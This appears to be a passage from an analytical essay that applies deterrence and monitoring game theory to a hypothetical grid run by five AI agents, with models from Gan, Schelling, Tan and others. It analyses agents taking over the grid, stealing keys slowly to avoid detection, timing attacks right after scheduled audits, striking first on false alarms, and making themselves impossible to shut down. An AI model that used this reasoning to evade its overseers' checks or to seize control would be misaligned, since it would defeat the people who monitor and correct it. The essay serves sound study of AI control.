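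The other feature speeds up the response. The agreements cover diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find material missing do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. A similar rule for the grid would let the four agents act as soon as they detected that a neighbor held keys it shouldn't have, without first establishing why it had them.

The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. Protracted diversion gives inspectors more time but leaves a fainter trace. An agent that copied one key a week would be hard for its peers to detect for the same reason.

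### How likely timely detection has to be

The 2022 glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. We can calculate how much detection is enough if we are willing to assume payoffs. Let q be the chance that the other agents stop a takeover in time. An attempt then earns T with probability 1 − q and R with probability q, so an agent cooperates if

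C ≥ (1 − q)T + qR,

which gives

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.318.

An agent's patience had to reach this same threshold in repeated play. The average daily value of cheating there was (1 − δ)T + δR, which is the same expression with the discount factor δ in place of q. An agent's peers can do little about its patience, but they can raise q by detecting attacks sooner or responding faster.

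Deterrence depends on q, the chance of stopping the attack, which requires both timely detection and an effective response. If the four agents would notice half of all attempts in time but their response would work only half the time, q is 0.25 and the threat fails to deter. The attacker acts on its own estimate of q, so an agent that wrongly believes it can avoid detection will attack however good the monitoring is.

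The threshold of 0.318 depends on Gan's assumption that two parties share control equally. It rises to 0.61 if an agent on the grid instead expects only a fifth of the control, both under cooperation and in open conflict, and Gan's other figures stay the same. C then falls to 1.42 and R to 0.28, while a successful takeover is still worth 3.2. Dividing control among more agents therefore makes deterrence harder, because each agent has less to lose while the value of a successful takeover doesn't change.

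A penalty for failed attempts has the opposite effect. If the peers can take a further 1.0 from an attacker they stop, the threshold falls from 0.318 to 0.219. The peers could then deter the attack with less monitoring, but a larger share of any remaining attempts would succeed.

### Gan's model of monitoring

Gan uses this calculation to work out how much monitoring an agreement needs. The model concerns two states, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind, that agree to pause development for 36 months. The leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly carry on. A state that learns in time that the other is cheating will restart its own program, because a contested race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6.

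Evidence of cheating arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of a finding in the next month is the same however long the monitors have already waited. Over a response window of w months, the chance that no finding arrives is exp(−mw), so the chance of timely detection is

1 − exp(−mw).

To deter defection, the probability of detecting it within the window must be at least 0.318, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The minimum level of monitoring is therefore 0.383/w. With a window of 12 months, that is 0.0319 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring this slow would usually fail to detect a defection within the window, but it is enough to deter. At that level the cheater has a 32 percent chance of losing 1.5 and a 68 percent chance of gaining 0.7, so the expected gain is zero.

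The monitoring rate also has a maximum. In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of m findings per month lowers each state's payoff by 27m. Without that loss, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement can hold only if the minimum rate is no higher than this maximum.

Even then, the states may not cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, so a race remains an equilibrium at any level of monitoring. Gan shows that monitoring can make cooperation stable once each side expects the other to cooperate.

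### Deterring attempts and preventing successes

Monitoring that is sufficient to deter a rational attacker can still let most attacks succeed. The table shows the effect of different levels of monitoring over Gan's 12-month window. The last row is derived from Gan's formula for keeping the success rate below a chosen limit.

| Level of monitoring | Findings per month | Average wait | Attempts that succeed | Cost to each state |
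|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for deterrence | 0.0319 | 31 months | 68% | 0.86 |
| Most the states will pay for | 0.0556 | 18 months | 51% | 1.50 |
| Enough to stop 99 in 100 | 0.384 | 2.6 months | 1% | 10.4 |

Cutting the success rate of attempted defections to 1 percent takes twelve times as much monitoring as deterrence does. That much monitoring would cost almost seven times what either state gains from cooperating, so neither would accept it. At the highest level of monitoring they would accept, about half of all attempts would still succeed.

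This matters only if deterrence can fail. An AI agent may attack because of a software fault or a corrupted instruction, or because it misjudges its chances. The ten agents described earlier each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per period of attempting a takeover regardless of the consequences. Without monitoring, the risk of losing the grid within 1,000 periods was 63 percent. The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence would reduce that risk only to 49 percent. If only 1 percent of attempts succeeded, the risk would be about 1 percent.

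For recoverable offenses, just enough monitoring to make defection unprofitable might suffice. When a defection is unrecoverable, its chance of success matters as much as the incentive to attempt it. A group that reports only that its monitoring makes defection unprofitable leaves out that chance.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while both states pause. A follower that begins to cheat in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that begins on the first day, but has 16 times as much computing power. In the model, this makes its own research four times as fast at the same level of capability, so it catches up with the leader in less time.

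| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum findings per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, cooperation stops being worth more than a race, which is worth 1.0. By then the window has fallen to 6.89 months, and the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating has reached the ceiling. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither state would find it worthwhile. The leader's visible advantage has not changed by this point, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has.

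The date is sensitive to the assumptions. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its program, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. It also lasts until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the states also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and to verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's example it lasts until month 25.5.

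A fixed deadline for detection can become useless without anybody noticing, because the window for detecting cheating in time shrinks during the pause. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a finding that arrives ten months after the cheating began is in time. If the cheating begins in month 12, a finding that takes ten months comes more than a month too late.

On the grid, a small increase in the attacker's speed could close the window faster than it does in Gan's model. If better software cuts the attacker's time from ten hours to five and the owners still take as long to agree, the window shrinks from seven hours to two. Halving the attacker's time again, to two and a half hours, would eliminate the window.

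### Near equals have less time

In Gan's model, equally matched rivals have less time to respond to each other, because the leader's window comes from its lead. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research closes the same gap in 6.0 months. An agreement requires 6.89 months, so it can't start. If the follower also has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with this follower possible at the start, since the required window would fall to 3.45 months.

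When two states are exactly equal, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. This leaves no time to detect the cheating, so no finite amount of monitoring deters it. An agreement between equals can work only if a small lead is harmless. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it never starts if six months is enough.

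Many AI agents will be nearly equal in capability, since companies often build them on the same few models. Whether they have time to detect a defection before the damage is done depends on what they are guarding. On the grid, a thief that is no more capable than its neighbors still has to copy four sets of keys, so the locks give the other agents time to detect it regardless of who is ahead. If a small advantage in speed or skill were enough for an agent to get everything it needed, its near-equal peers would have no such time.

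### What the model leaves out

In several respects, Gan's model makes monitoring look easier than it would be. All findings in the model are true and public, so the states never have to investigate a false alarm or persuade a doubtful ally. The chance of a finding depends only on the monitoring the states have set up, and a cheater can't reduce it by hiding better or working more slowly. A response made within the window always restores a contested race. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, although a state that opens its data centers to inspectors might expose itself to other dangers. Gan also notes that states would need more monitoring if they discounted the future, because a later penalty would deter less.

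Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The game covers one round of decisions, and Gan points out that the prospect of renewing the agreement could make cooperation easier. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats for the full 36 months does overtake the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. If all that mattered was who reached that level first, the leader could recover from this defection.

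The payoffs also assume lower risks than the scenario behind Gan's simulations. In that scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and a full 36-month pause does so 2.3 percent of the time. At first, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would be empty and no monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the shrinking window has made monitoring too expensive, so cooperation is possible for only about four months.

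This last result applies directly to the grid, where a response deters a thief only if its peers would choose to carry it out. If the only way to stop the thief were to cut power to the whole region, they might prefer to let it keep the keys, and a thief that knew this would not fear detection.

### Auditing agents with a ten-minute window

The same formula applies to software agents, though they may have minutes where Gan's states have months. Suppose a takeover takes 12 minutes and the other agents need two minutes to respond, so they must detect it within the first ten. Suppose also that the agents audit each other, and that any audit during a takeover reveals it.

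If audits come at known times, an attacker will start just after one. With 11 minutes between audits, the attacker always succeeds because the next audit comes a minute too late. Audits have to come at least every ten minutes, or 144 times a day for each agent, and at that frequency they catch every attempt.

Auditing at random times can deter defection with far fewer audits. Suppose an audit is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. If the average interval is a minutes, the chance of an audit within the 10-minute window is 1 − exp(−10/a). This reaches 0.318, the chance needed for deterrence with Gan's payoffs, when a is 26 minutes, or about 55 audits a day. The timing must not depend on when earlier audits happened. If the agents instead picked one random moment in each hour, an attacker that passed an audit at five past would know that the next one was at least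 55 minutes away.

As in Gan's model, 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. Cutting that to 1 percent would take a random audit every 2.2 minutes on average, or about 660 a day, more than four times as many as the fixed schedule needs to stop every attempt. Random auditing therefore takes fewer audits to make an attack unprofitable, but a regular schedule takes fewer to stop attacks that happen anyway. For a defection that nobody can undo, the agents should prefer the regular schedule if they can run that many audits.

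If four agents share the work of auditing the fifth, at random times and independently of each other, each needs to audit it only once every 104 minutes on average to deter an attack. If each audit has only a 50 percent chance of revealing a takeover, they need to audit twice as often. Doubling the rate is enough only if an attacker who fools one audit is no more likely to fool the next, which is unlikely if all the auditors look for the same signs.

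Involving people would be a bigger problem. Schwartau allows nine minutes for notifying somebody, getting them to the right place and fixing the problem, which would shrink the window for detection from ten minutes to three. Scheduled audits would then have to come every three minutes, and random ones about every eight. If the human response took 12 minutes or more, no audit schedule would help.

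The agents would therefore have to respond automatically, which makes false alarms more serious. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5 percent in its statistical tests, because it can investigate a discrepancy before accusing anyone. If five agents were each audited every ten minutes, there would be 720 audits a day, and a 5 percent rate would produce 36 false alarms. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one about every two weeks. Each time, the other agents would cut off an innocent agent within two minutes, probably before its owner had read the alert.

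## When agents strike first because they fear being struck

In the cases so far, agents have attacked the grid because they wanted to control it or had malfunctioned. An agent may also attack even if it would prefer that everyone kept the rule. If it believes a neighbor is about to take all the keys, taking them first may look like the only way to keep its own. Monitoring can reduce this fear, but a false alarm can trigger the attack.

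### Schelling's burglar

Schelling (1958) studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military on nuclear strategy. The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. The paper's best-known example is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each might shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling points out that business partners who could run off with their joint assets have the same payoffs, so the problem closely matches the grid.

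Schelling built a model to see whether rational players' fears could feed on each other, so that a small chance of attack grows with every round of "he thinks I think". Two players each get 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. Both prefer peace, but each has a known probability of attacking anyway, because it is irrational, makes a mistake or has motives that the payoffs leave out. If this probability is 20 percent for each player, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both plan to wait. If it is 80 percent, planning to wait is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

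In this model, each player takes the other's probability into account and waits as long as both probabilities are below 50 percent. If either is above 50 percent, the other player has reason to attack in self-defense, and both attack.

Schelling gets the same result when the players take turns and each turn carries a separate risk of an irrational attack. Each player considers the total risk over all future turns, and if it is too high, whoever moves first attacks immediately. AI agents that act every second have many turns over which this risk can accumulate.

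Fear can still build up step by step if the players become more likely to attack as they grow more nervous, rather than making a definite choice between attacking and waiting. The burglar sees the householder's hand shake, becomes more nervous, and frightens the householder further. Schelling suggests that a group deciding by vote could behave the same way if its members have different thresholds for attacking and the result depends partly on who turns up. Four agents with different owners, voting on whether to cut off the fifth, might be such a group.

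### How sure an agent has to be

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) puts the decision into a simple table in which the United States and the Soviet Union each choose between "Strike" and "Wait". Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, defines a side's "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy strike at which it would be indifferent between the two. He gives striking first the same value whether or not the enemy was about to strike. Schelling's more general formula also covers the case in which both sides strike, and it is easy to write in Gan's notation.

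Let F be the value to an agent of striking first against a peer that can still retaliate.

| The agent's choice | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Strike | F | R = 1.0 |

If the agent thinks the other will strike with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p)C + pS and striking is worth (1 − p)F + pR. Striking is better if p(R − S) is greater than (1 − p)(C − F), which gives

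p > (C − F)/((C − F) + (R − S)).

The agent loses C − F by attacking a peer that would have waited, and R − S by waiting when its peer attacks. With Gan's payoffs, R − S is 0.4, so how the two losses compare depends on F.

F in turn depends on q, the chance that the victims stop the takeover in time. As before, an attempt is worth (1 − q)T + qR on average, so F is 3.2 − 2.2q.

| Chance of an effective response | F | An agent strikes if it thinks the chance of attack is above |
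|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 79% |
| 75% | 1.55 | 70% |
| 50% | 2.10 | 50% |
| 40% | 2.32 | 31% |
| 32.7% | 2.48 | 5% |
| Below 31.8% | Above 2.50 | Always strikes |

When a response is certain, an agent strikes first only if it strongly suspects that the other agent will strike. When F is 2.48, a one-in-twenty chance that the other will strike is enough to make it strike first. If F exceeds C, striking is better whatever the other agent does, so the agents are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

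Fear of attack increases the amount of monitoring a group needs. A 31.8 percent chance of stopping a takeover was just enough to deter an agent that had nothing to fear from its peers. At that level F equals C, so the slightest fear of attack makes striking worthwhile. A group with only enough monitoring to make a takeover unprofitable is therefore stable only while all its members trust each other completely. Raising the chance of an effective response from 32.7 to 50 percent raises the tolerable level of fear tenfold.

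The number of peers an agent has to worry about also matters. If four peers might each strike independently, the risk reaches the 5 percent threshold when each has only a 1.2 percent chance of striking, and the 79 percent threshold when each has about a 32 percent chance.

When F is below C, each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a "trust dilemma" and argue that the race to build superintelligent AI is one. They reason that such a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining democracy, so a state that cares most about its survival should prefer that nobody race. If they are right, states have more to gain from reassuring each other than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

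### Surviving the first blow

Nuclear strategists tried to raise these thresholds through second-strike ability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Ellsberg recommended protecting retaliatory forces in ways that added little to a side's power to strike first, such as putting missiles on submarines. An enemy would then gain so little by striking first that it might prefer to wait even if it were certain of being attacked.

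He contrasted this with a proposal to place unprotected, slow-reacting missiles at fixed sites in Europe. These would have done little to deter a Soviet attack, since Soviet missiles and bombers could have destroyed them without warning. But they would have been dangerous to the Soviet Union if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more to lose by waiting, and the United States more to gain by striking, so both sides' critical risks would have fallen. Software that lets an agent on the grid disable its neighbors would have the same effect if those neighbors could easily disable that software first.

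*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) turned this reasoning into a measure for comparing nuclear forces. It defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. The measure compares how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. Kent and colleagues judged the forces of the time reasonably stable. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because stability depended more on the types of weapon and how each side based them.

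Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an explicit formula for an index of this kind:

(A's cost of striking first / A's cost of striking second) × (B's cost of striking first / B's cost of striking second).

An index value near 1 means that striking first brings hardly any advantage. In one example, two equal sides each have 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 that would survive an attack. The index falls to about 0.4 when each vulnerable missile carries three warheads, because a first strike becomes more effective and more damaging to the side that suffers it.

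To adapt the index to the grid, we can define an agent's cost as its loss compared with full cooperation. An agent loses C − F by striking first and C − S, or 1.9, by striking second. If F is 1.0, each side's ratio is 0.79 and the index is 0.62. If F is 2.48, the ratio is 0.01 and the index is close to zero. We could use an index like this to check whether a change to the grid makes a panic more likely, even if no agent currently wants to attack.

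Canavan also finds that uncertainty about who would strike first can prevent a conflict. In the same example with five warheads per vulnerable missile, a side loses 0.33 by striking first, 0.38 by doing nothing, and 0.74 by striking second. A side that was sure of going first would attack, but with only an even chance of going first it would expect to lose about 0.54 and would prefer peace. To prefer attacking, it would need to be at least 88 percent sure of going first. AI agents that react at similar speeds may be less sure than that, although one that had secretly prepared could be more sure.

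Protecting an attacker from retaliation has the opposite effect to protecting a victim's ability to retaliate. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that a nationwide missile defense deployed by either superpower would generally make a first strike more likely to benefit the attacker. They thought a small system might stop accidental launches and attacks by third countries without this effect. Neighbors would likewise have good reason to worry about an agent on the grid that made its own systems impossible to shut down, even if it called this a precaution.

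On the grid, an agent could preserve its ability to strike second by keeping spare keys offline, or its owner could station engineers who can disconnect the lines by hand. If these measures work, neighbors have less to gain by attacking, so F falls, and the agent has less to lose by waiting, so S rises. Even if F stays at 2.48, raising S from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the threshold for a strike from 5 to 17 percent. If S reaches 1.0, an agent has no reason to strike out of fear.

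Such measures also make a takeover recoverable, if the victims can always use them to take the grid back. The spare keys must work even after a complete takeover, when the attacker controls the electricity that the other agents' computers need. They would give false security if the victims had no powered computer on which to use them.

### How an alarm can cause an attack

Suppose an agent regularly checks a neighbor for signs of a takeover attempt, and the neighbor is making one during 1 in 1,000 checks. The checks detect a real attempt 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time.

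In 100,000 checks there will be about 100 real attempts, of which 90 trigger an alarm. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so the chance that an alarm signals a real attempt is about 8 percent.

If F is 1.0, this chance of attack is far below the 79 percent threshold and the agent can wait and investigate, but if F is 2.48, it is above the 5 percent threshold and the agent strikes. Without monitoring, the agent would have put the chance of attack at 0.1 percent and left its neighbor alone. With monitoring, it attacks 1,089 times in 100,000 checks, and 999 of those attacks, about ten times the number of real attempts, hit a neighbor that had done nothing wrong.

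Better monitoring can increase mistaken strikes before it reduces them. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, an alarm would mean only a 4.3 percent chance of an attack, and the agent would ignore it. Halving the rate to 1 percent raises that chance just enough for the agent to strike. Cutting the rate to 0.1 percent reduces mistaken strikes to about 100, which is still as many as there are real attempts.

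A second check helps much more if its errors are independent of the first check's. Waiting for two alarms in a row would cut the mistaken strikes from 999 to about 10 and still catch 81 of the 100 real attempts. But an agent with only minutes to respond may not have time for a second check.

If the neighbor knows that the agent strikes at every alarm, it faces a 1 percent chance of an unprovoked attack at each check, however well it behaves. Over five checks, the chance rises to 4.9 percent, just above the neighbor's own threshold. The neighbor therefore has reason to strike before the checks take place, even though neither agent ever wanted the grid.

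Schelling found the same danger in military warning systems. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms. A side that feels less safe makes its system more sensitive, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. This makes the other side less safe, so it usually makes its own system more sensitive too. Each side's choice is sensible given the other's, but both would be better off with less sensitive systems. If the two sides are equally likely to launch a deliberate attack and must have identical systems, the best bargain in Schelling's model is for neither to have a warning system.

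That conclusion doesn't hold when winning a war is worth more than peace, because without some warning, a surprise attack is too tempting. This exception applies to the grid, where a successful takeover is worth 3.2 and cooperation 2.5, so the agents can't solve the problem by agreeing not to monitor each other.

An agreement to react less quickly would also be hard to enforce, because each side can see the other's radar but not the instructions for interpreting it in a crisis. Schelling therefore suggests that the sides visibly limit their own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve each other's warning systems. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

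Owners of AI agents may have an advantage here because they could show each other the code that determines what happens after an alarm. This would help only if the code does determine the response. If a language model makes the decision, reading its instructions won't reliably show how it would act on an ambiguous alarm.

All these calculations assume that agents estimate the risks sensibly. Davis (1989) argues in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that strategists gave such calculations too much weight. He imagined many ways a leader might come to launch a nuclear attack and compared them with psychological research on bad decisions. Most of these scenarios involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that war was inevitable or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first. He proposed preparing information in advance to counter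 such beliefs in a crisis. AI agents may not make the same mistakes as frightened leaders, but a wrong belief about p would be just as dangerous in an agent that calculated perfectly from it.

### When everyone would share the catastrophe

A takeover might also go wrong and destroy the grid for everybody. Two recent models of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, give opposite results on whether agents are more careful when they all stand to lose everything.

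In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two states each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and in the simplest version the leader then gets its whole value, V, and the follower gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

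follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If V is 50, I is 10, D is 100 and the AGI has an even chance of being safe, for example, the leader can expect to lose 35 and the follower 50. Each state would therefore rather lead, though both would do better if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, so that D is 1,000, the leader can expect to lose 485 and the follower 500, and the advantage of leading is still 15. Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it covers every V between 20 and 120 when D is 100, and between 20 and 1,020 when D is 1,000.

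Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back can expect to survive. In a standoff, the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection because the rival's AGI may cause the same catastrophe.

The danger can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as D increases. An AI agent that considered itself the most careful of the five on the grid could reason the same way.

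*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that a large enough shared loss can keep both sides from racing. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss c.

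Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is larger than this gain, a country that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, the payoffs are as follows.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If the rival holds back, the country should too as long as c is greater than 2. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 2 whatever the value of c, because the shared loss cancels in the right-hand column, as it does in Tan's model.

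The two models differ in what they assume about the rival. Abraham and colleagues assume that the rival has yet to choose its pace, so a country that holds back may prevent the catastrophe. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the country does not. Tan gives much the same explanation for the disagreement.

By the threshold formula, a country in this example should hold back as long as it thinks the probability that its rival will accelerate is less than 1 − 2/c, where c is the size of the catastrophe. That threshold is 33 percent when c is 3, 90 percent when c is 20, and 99 percent when c is 200. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only if the country is certain that its rival will accelerate, and Tan's result is correct for that case. If the country has any doubt, a large enough catastrophe will still deter it.

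However, even a huge shared cost does not guarantee restraint. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate at any value of c, because each will race if it is sure the other will. They conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

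Tan is more cautious about verification. A state can take its time over safety if verification shows that its rival is years from deploying, but a state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything if it learns that its rival has almost finished. On the grid, if monitoring showed that a neighbor had three of the four sets of keys it needed, agents might scramble for the fourth.

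Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One would require a state to deposit money before it deploys and forfeit the money if it deploys without a safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the leader as cautious as the two states would jointly want to be, and Tan admits nobody could pay that if D is the loss from global ruin. The states could also agree to share the benefits. In the example with D at 100, the follower would need about 45 percent of the value of a safe AGI. Sharing would directly reduce the fear of coming second, but the follower would have to trust the winner to pay.

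### Deterrence by sabotage

If nobody can punish a winner, rivals might threaten to sabotage the attempt instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter any bid for AI dominance this way. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The resemblance is partly misleading. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial.

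The threatened responses escalate, starting with states spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupting its training data or damaging the model. If this failed, they could openly attack the computers that run the data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centers and wider hostilities would be last resorts. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, because data centers above ground can't withstand modern missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

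They also suggest ways to prevent the threat from starting a war. States should make the steps of the escalation ladder clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for something worse. They should build data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was complying. This would be a form of mutual monitoring if each side's AI systems inspected the other's sites.

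Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that states should not race, but doubt that this kind of deterrence would stay stable. They worry mainly about escalation. Future AI projects may use large numbers of AIs to find and fix security flaws, and better surveillance may keep saboteurs out, which would leave missiles as the only threat. A state might also bomb a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. This is the same false-alarm problem as before, but it also risks nuclear war.

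They also point out that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. If a government doesn't think its rivals see advanced AI as a mortal threat, it won't expect them to sabotage its project and will go ahead with it. Deterrence also wouldn't last, because as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to make dangerous systems without huge data centers, leaving saboteurs without an obvious target. In the meantime, each state would have an incentive to build AIs that favor its own side and seek power over its rivals, which might make those AIs harder to control.

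Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. Racing also increases the risk of war, and they can't say whether racing or deterrence increases it more. Sabotage could allow more time for safety research and for agreements between states.

A similar threat among the five agents on the grid would be safer if sabotage were easy to undo. Pausing a neighbor's key-copying for ten minutes would do little harm if the alarm were false, so an agent could reasonably do it even if the alarm had only an 8 percent chance of being real. Wiping the neighbor's computers on the same evidence would usually destroy an innocent agent. Even a pause needs clear rules, because the neighbor can't easily tell whether it is a precaution or the start of a takeover.

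The nuclear comparison also suggests that each agent's ability to interrupt the others should be as hard to destroy as a missile submarine, so that it still works after an attack has begun. The systems that issue new keys should stay easy to interrupt, because an agent that started to protect them would give the others a reason to act before it finished.

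## What unequal power does to deterrence

The agents on the grid have so far been roughly equal, but one company may run a newer model than its rivals or give its agent far more computing power. Mutual monitoring can then fail because the other four agents are too weak or too slow to stop a takeover they see coming. They may also watch every step without understanding that the steps amount to a takeover.

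Modest shortfalls in the peers' understanding, speed and strength multiply. Suppose the four peers recognize a takeover half the time, act in time in 80 percent of those cases, and then win 80 percent of the fights. They would stop 32 percent of attempts (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is barely more than the 31.8 percent needed to deter an attack with Gan's payoffs, so a slight decline in any of the three rates would make a takeover worth attempting.

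### How strong an agent the others can deter

Since the peers have to stop at least 31.8 percent of attempts, an agent cooperates as long as its chance of success, s, is no more than the remaining 68.2 percent:

s ≤ (C − R)/(T − R) = (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.682.

To connect this chance to strength, we need an assumption about who wins a fight. A simple one is that the defector's chance of success equals its strength divided by the combined strength of the defector and the peers who respond in time. This formula is for illustration and isn't based on evidence about AI agents.

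| Defector's strength, compared with one peer | Peers who respond in time | Chance of success | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 20% | Yes |
| 5 times | 4 | 56% | Yes |
| 5 times | 2 | 71% | No |
| 10 times | 4 | 71% | No |

Halving the number of peers who respond in time has the same effect as doubling the defector's strength. The threat deters an agent up to (C − R)/(T − C), or 2.14, times as strong as all the responding peers together. If all four peers respond, they can deter an agent up to 8.6 times as strong as any one of them, but if only one responds, the limit falls to 2.1 times.

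These limits are probably too high. Gan's payoffs assume that two parties share control equally. If each of the five agents expects only a fifth of the control, the limit falls from 8.6 to 2.6. The limit also falls if strength matters more than the simple rule assumes. With Gan's payoffs, if the chance of success depended on the square of each side's strength, the four could deter an agent only up to 5.9 times as strong as one of them.

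An agent too strong to deter may still accept a better deal. An agent ten times as strong as each peer can expect 2.57 from an attack and 2.5 from cooperation. If the others gave it 52 percent of the control instead of half, it would gain as much from cooperating as from attacking, and they would do far better than in a fight.

### An agent that is about to become stronger

States don't always make such deals, even though *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to a risky and destructive fight. One reason they may fight anyway is that a rising state can't commit itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Its declining rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

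Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this. Two sides share a stream of benefits whose total value is B. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each can secure by fighting at time t, and δ is the discount factor. If side 1 is rising, peace breaks down when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side of the inequality measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus that the two parties save by not fighting. If both parties are very patient and a fight destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning.

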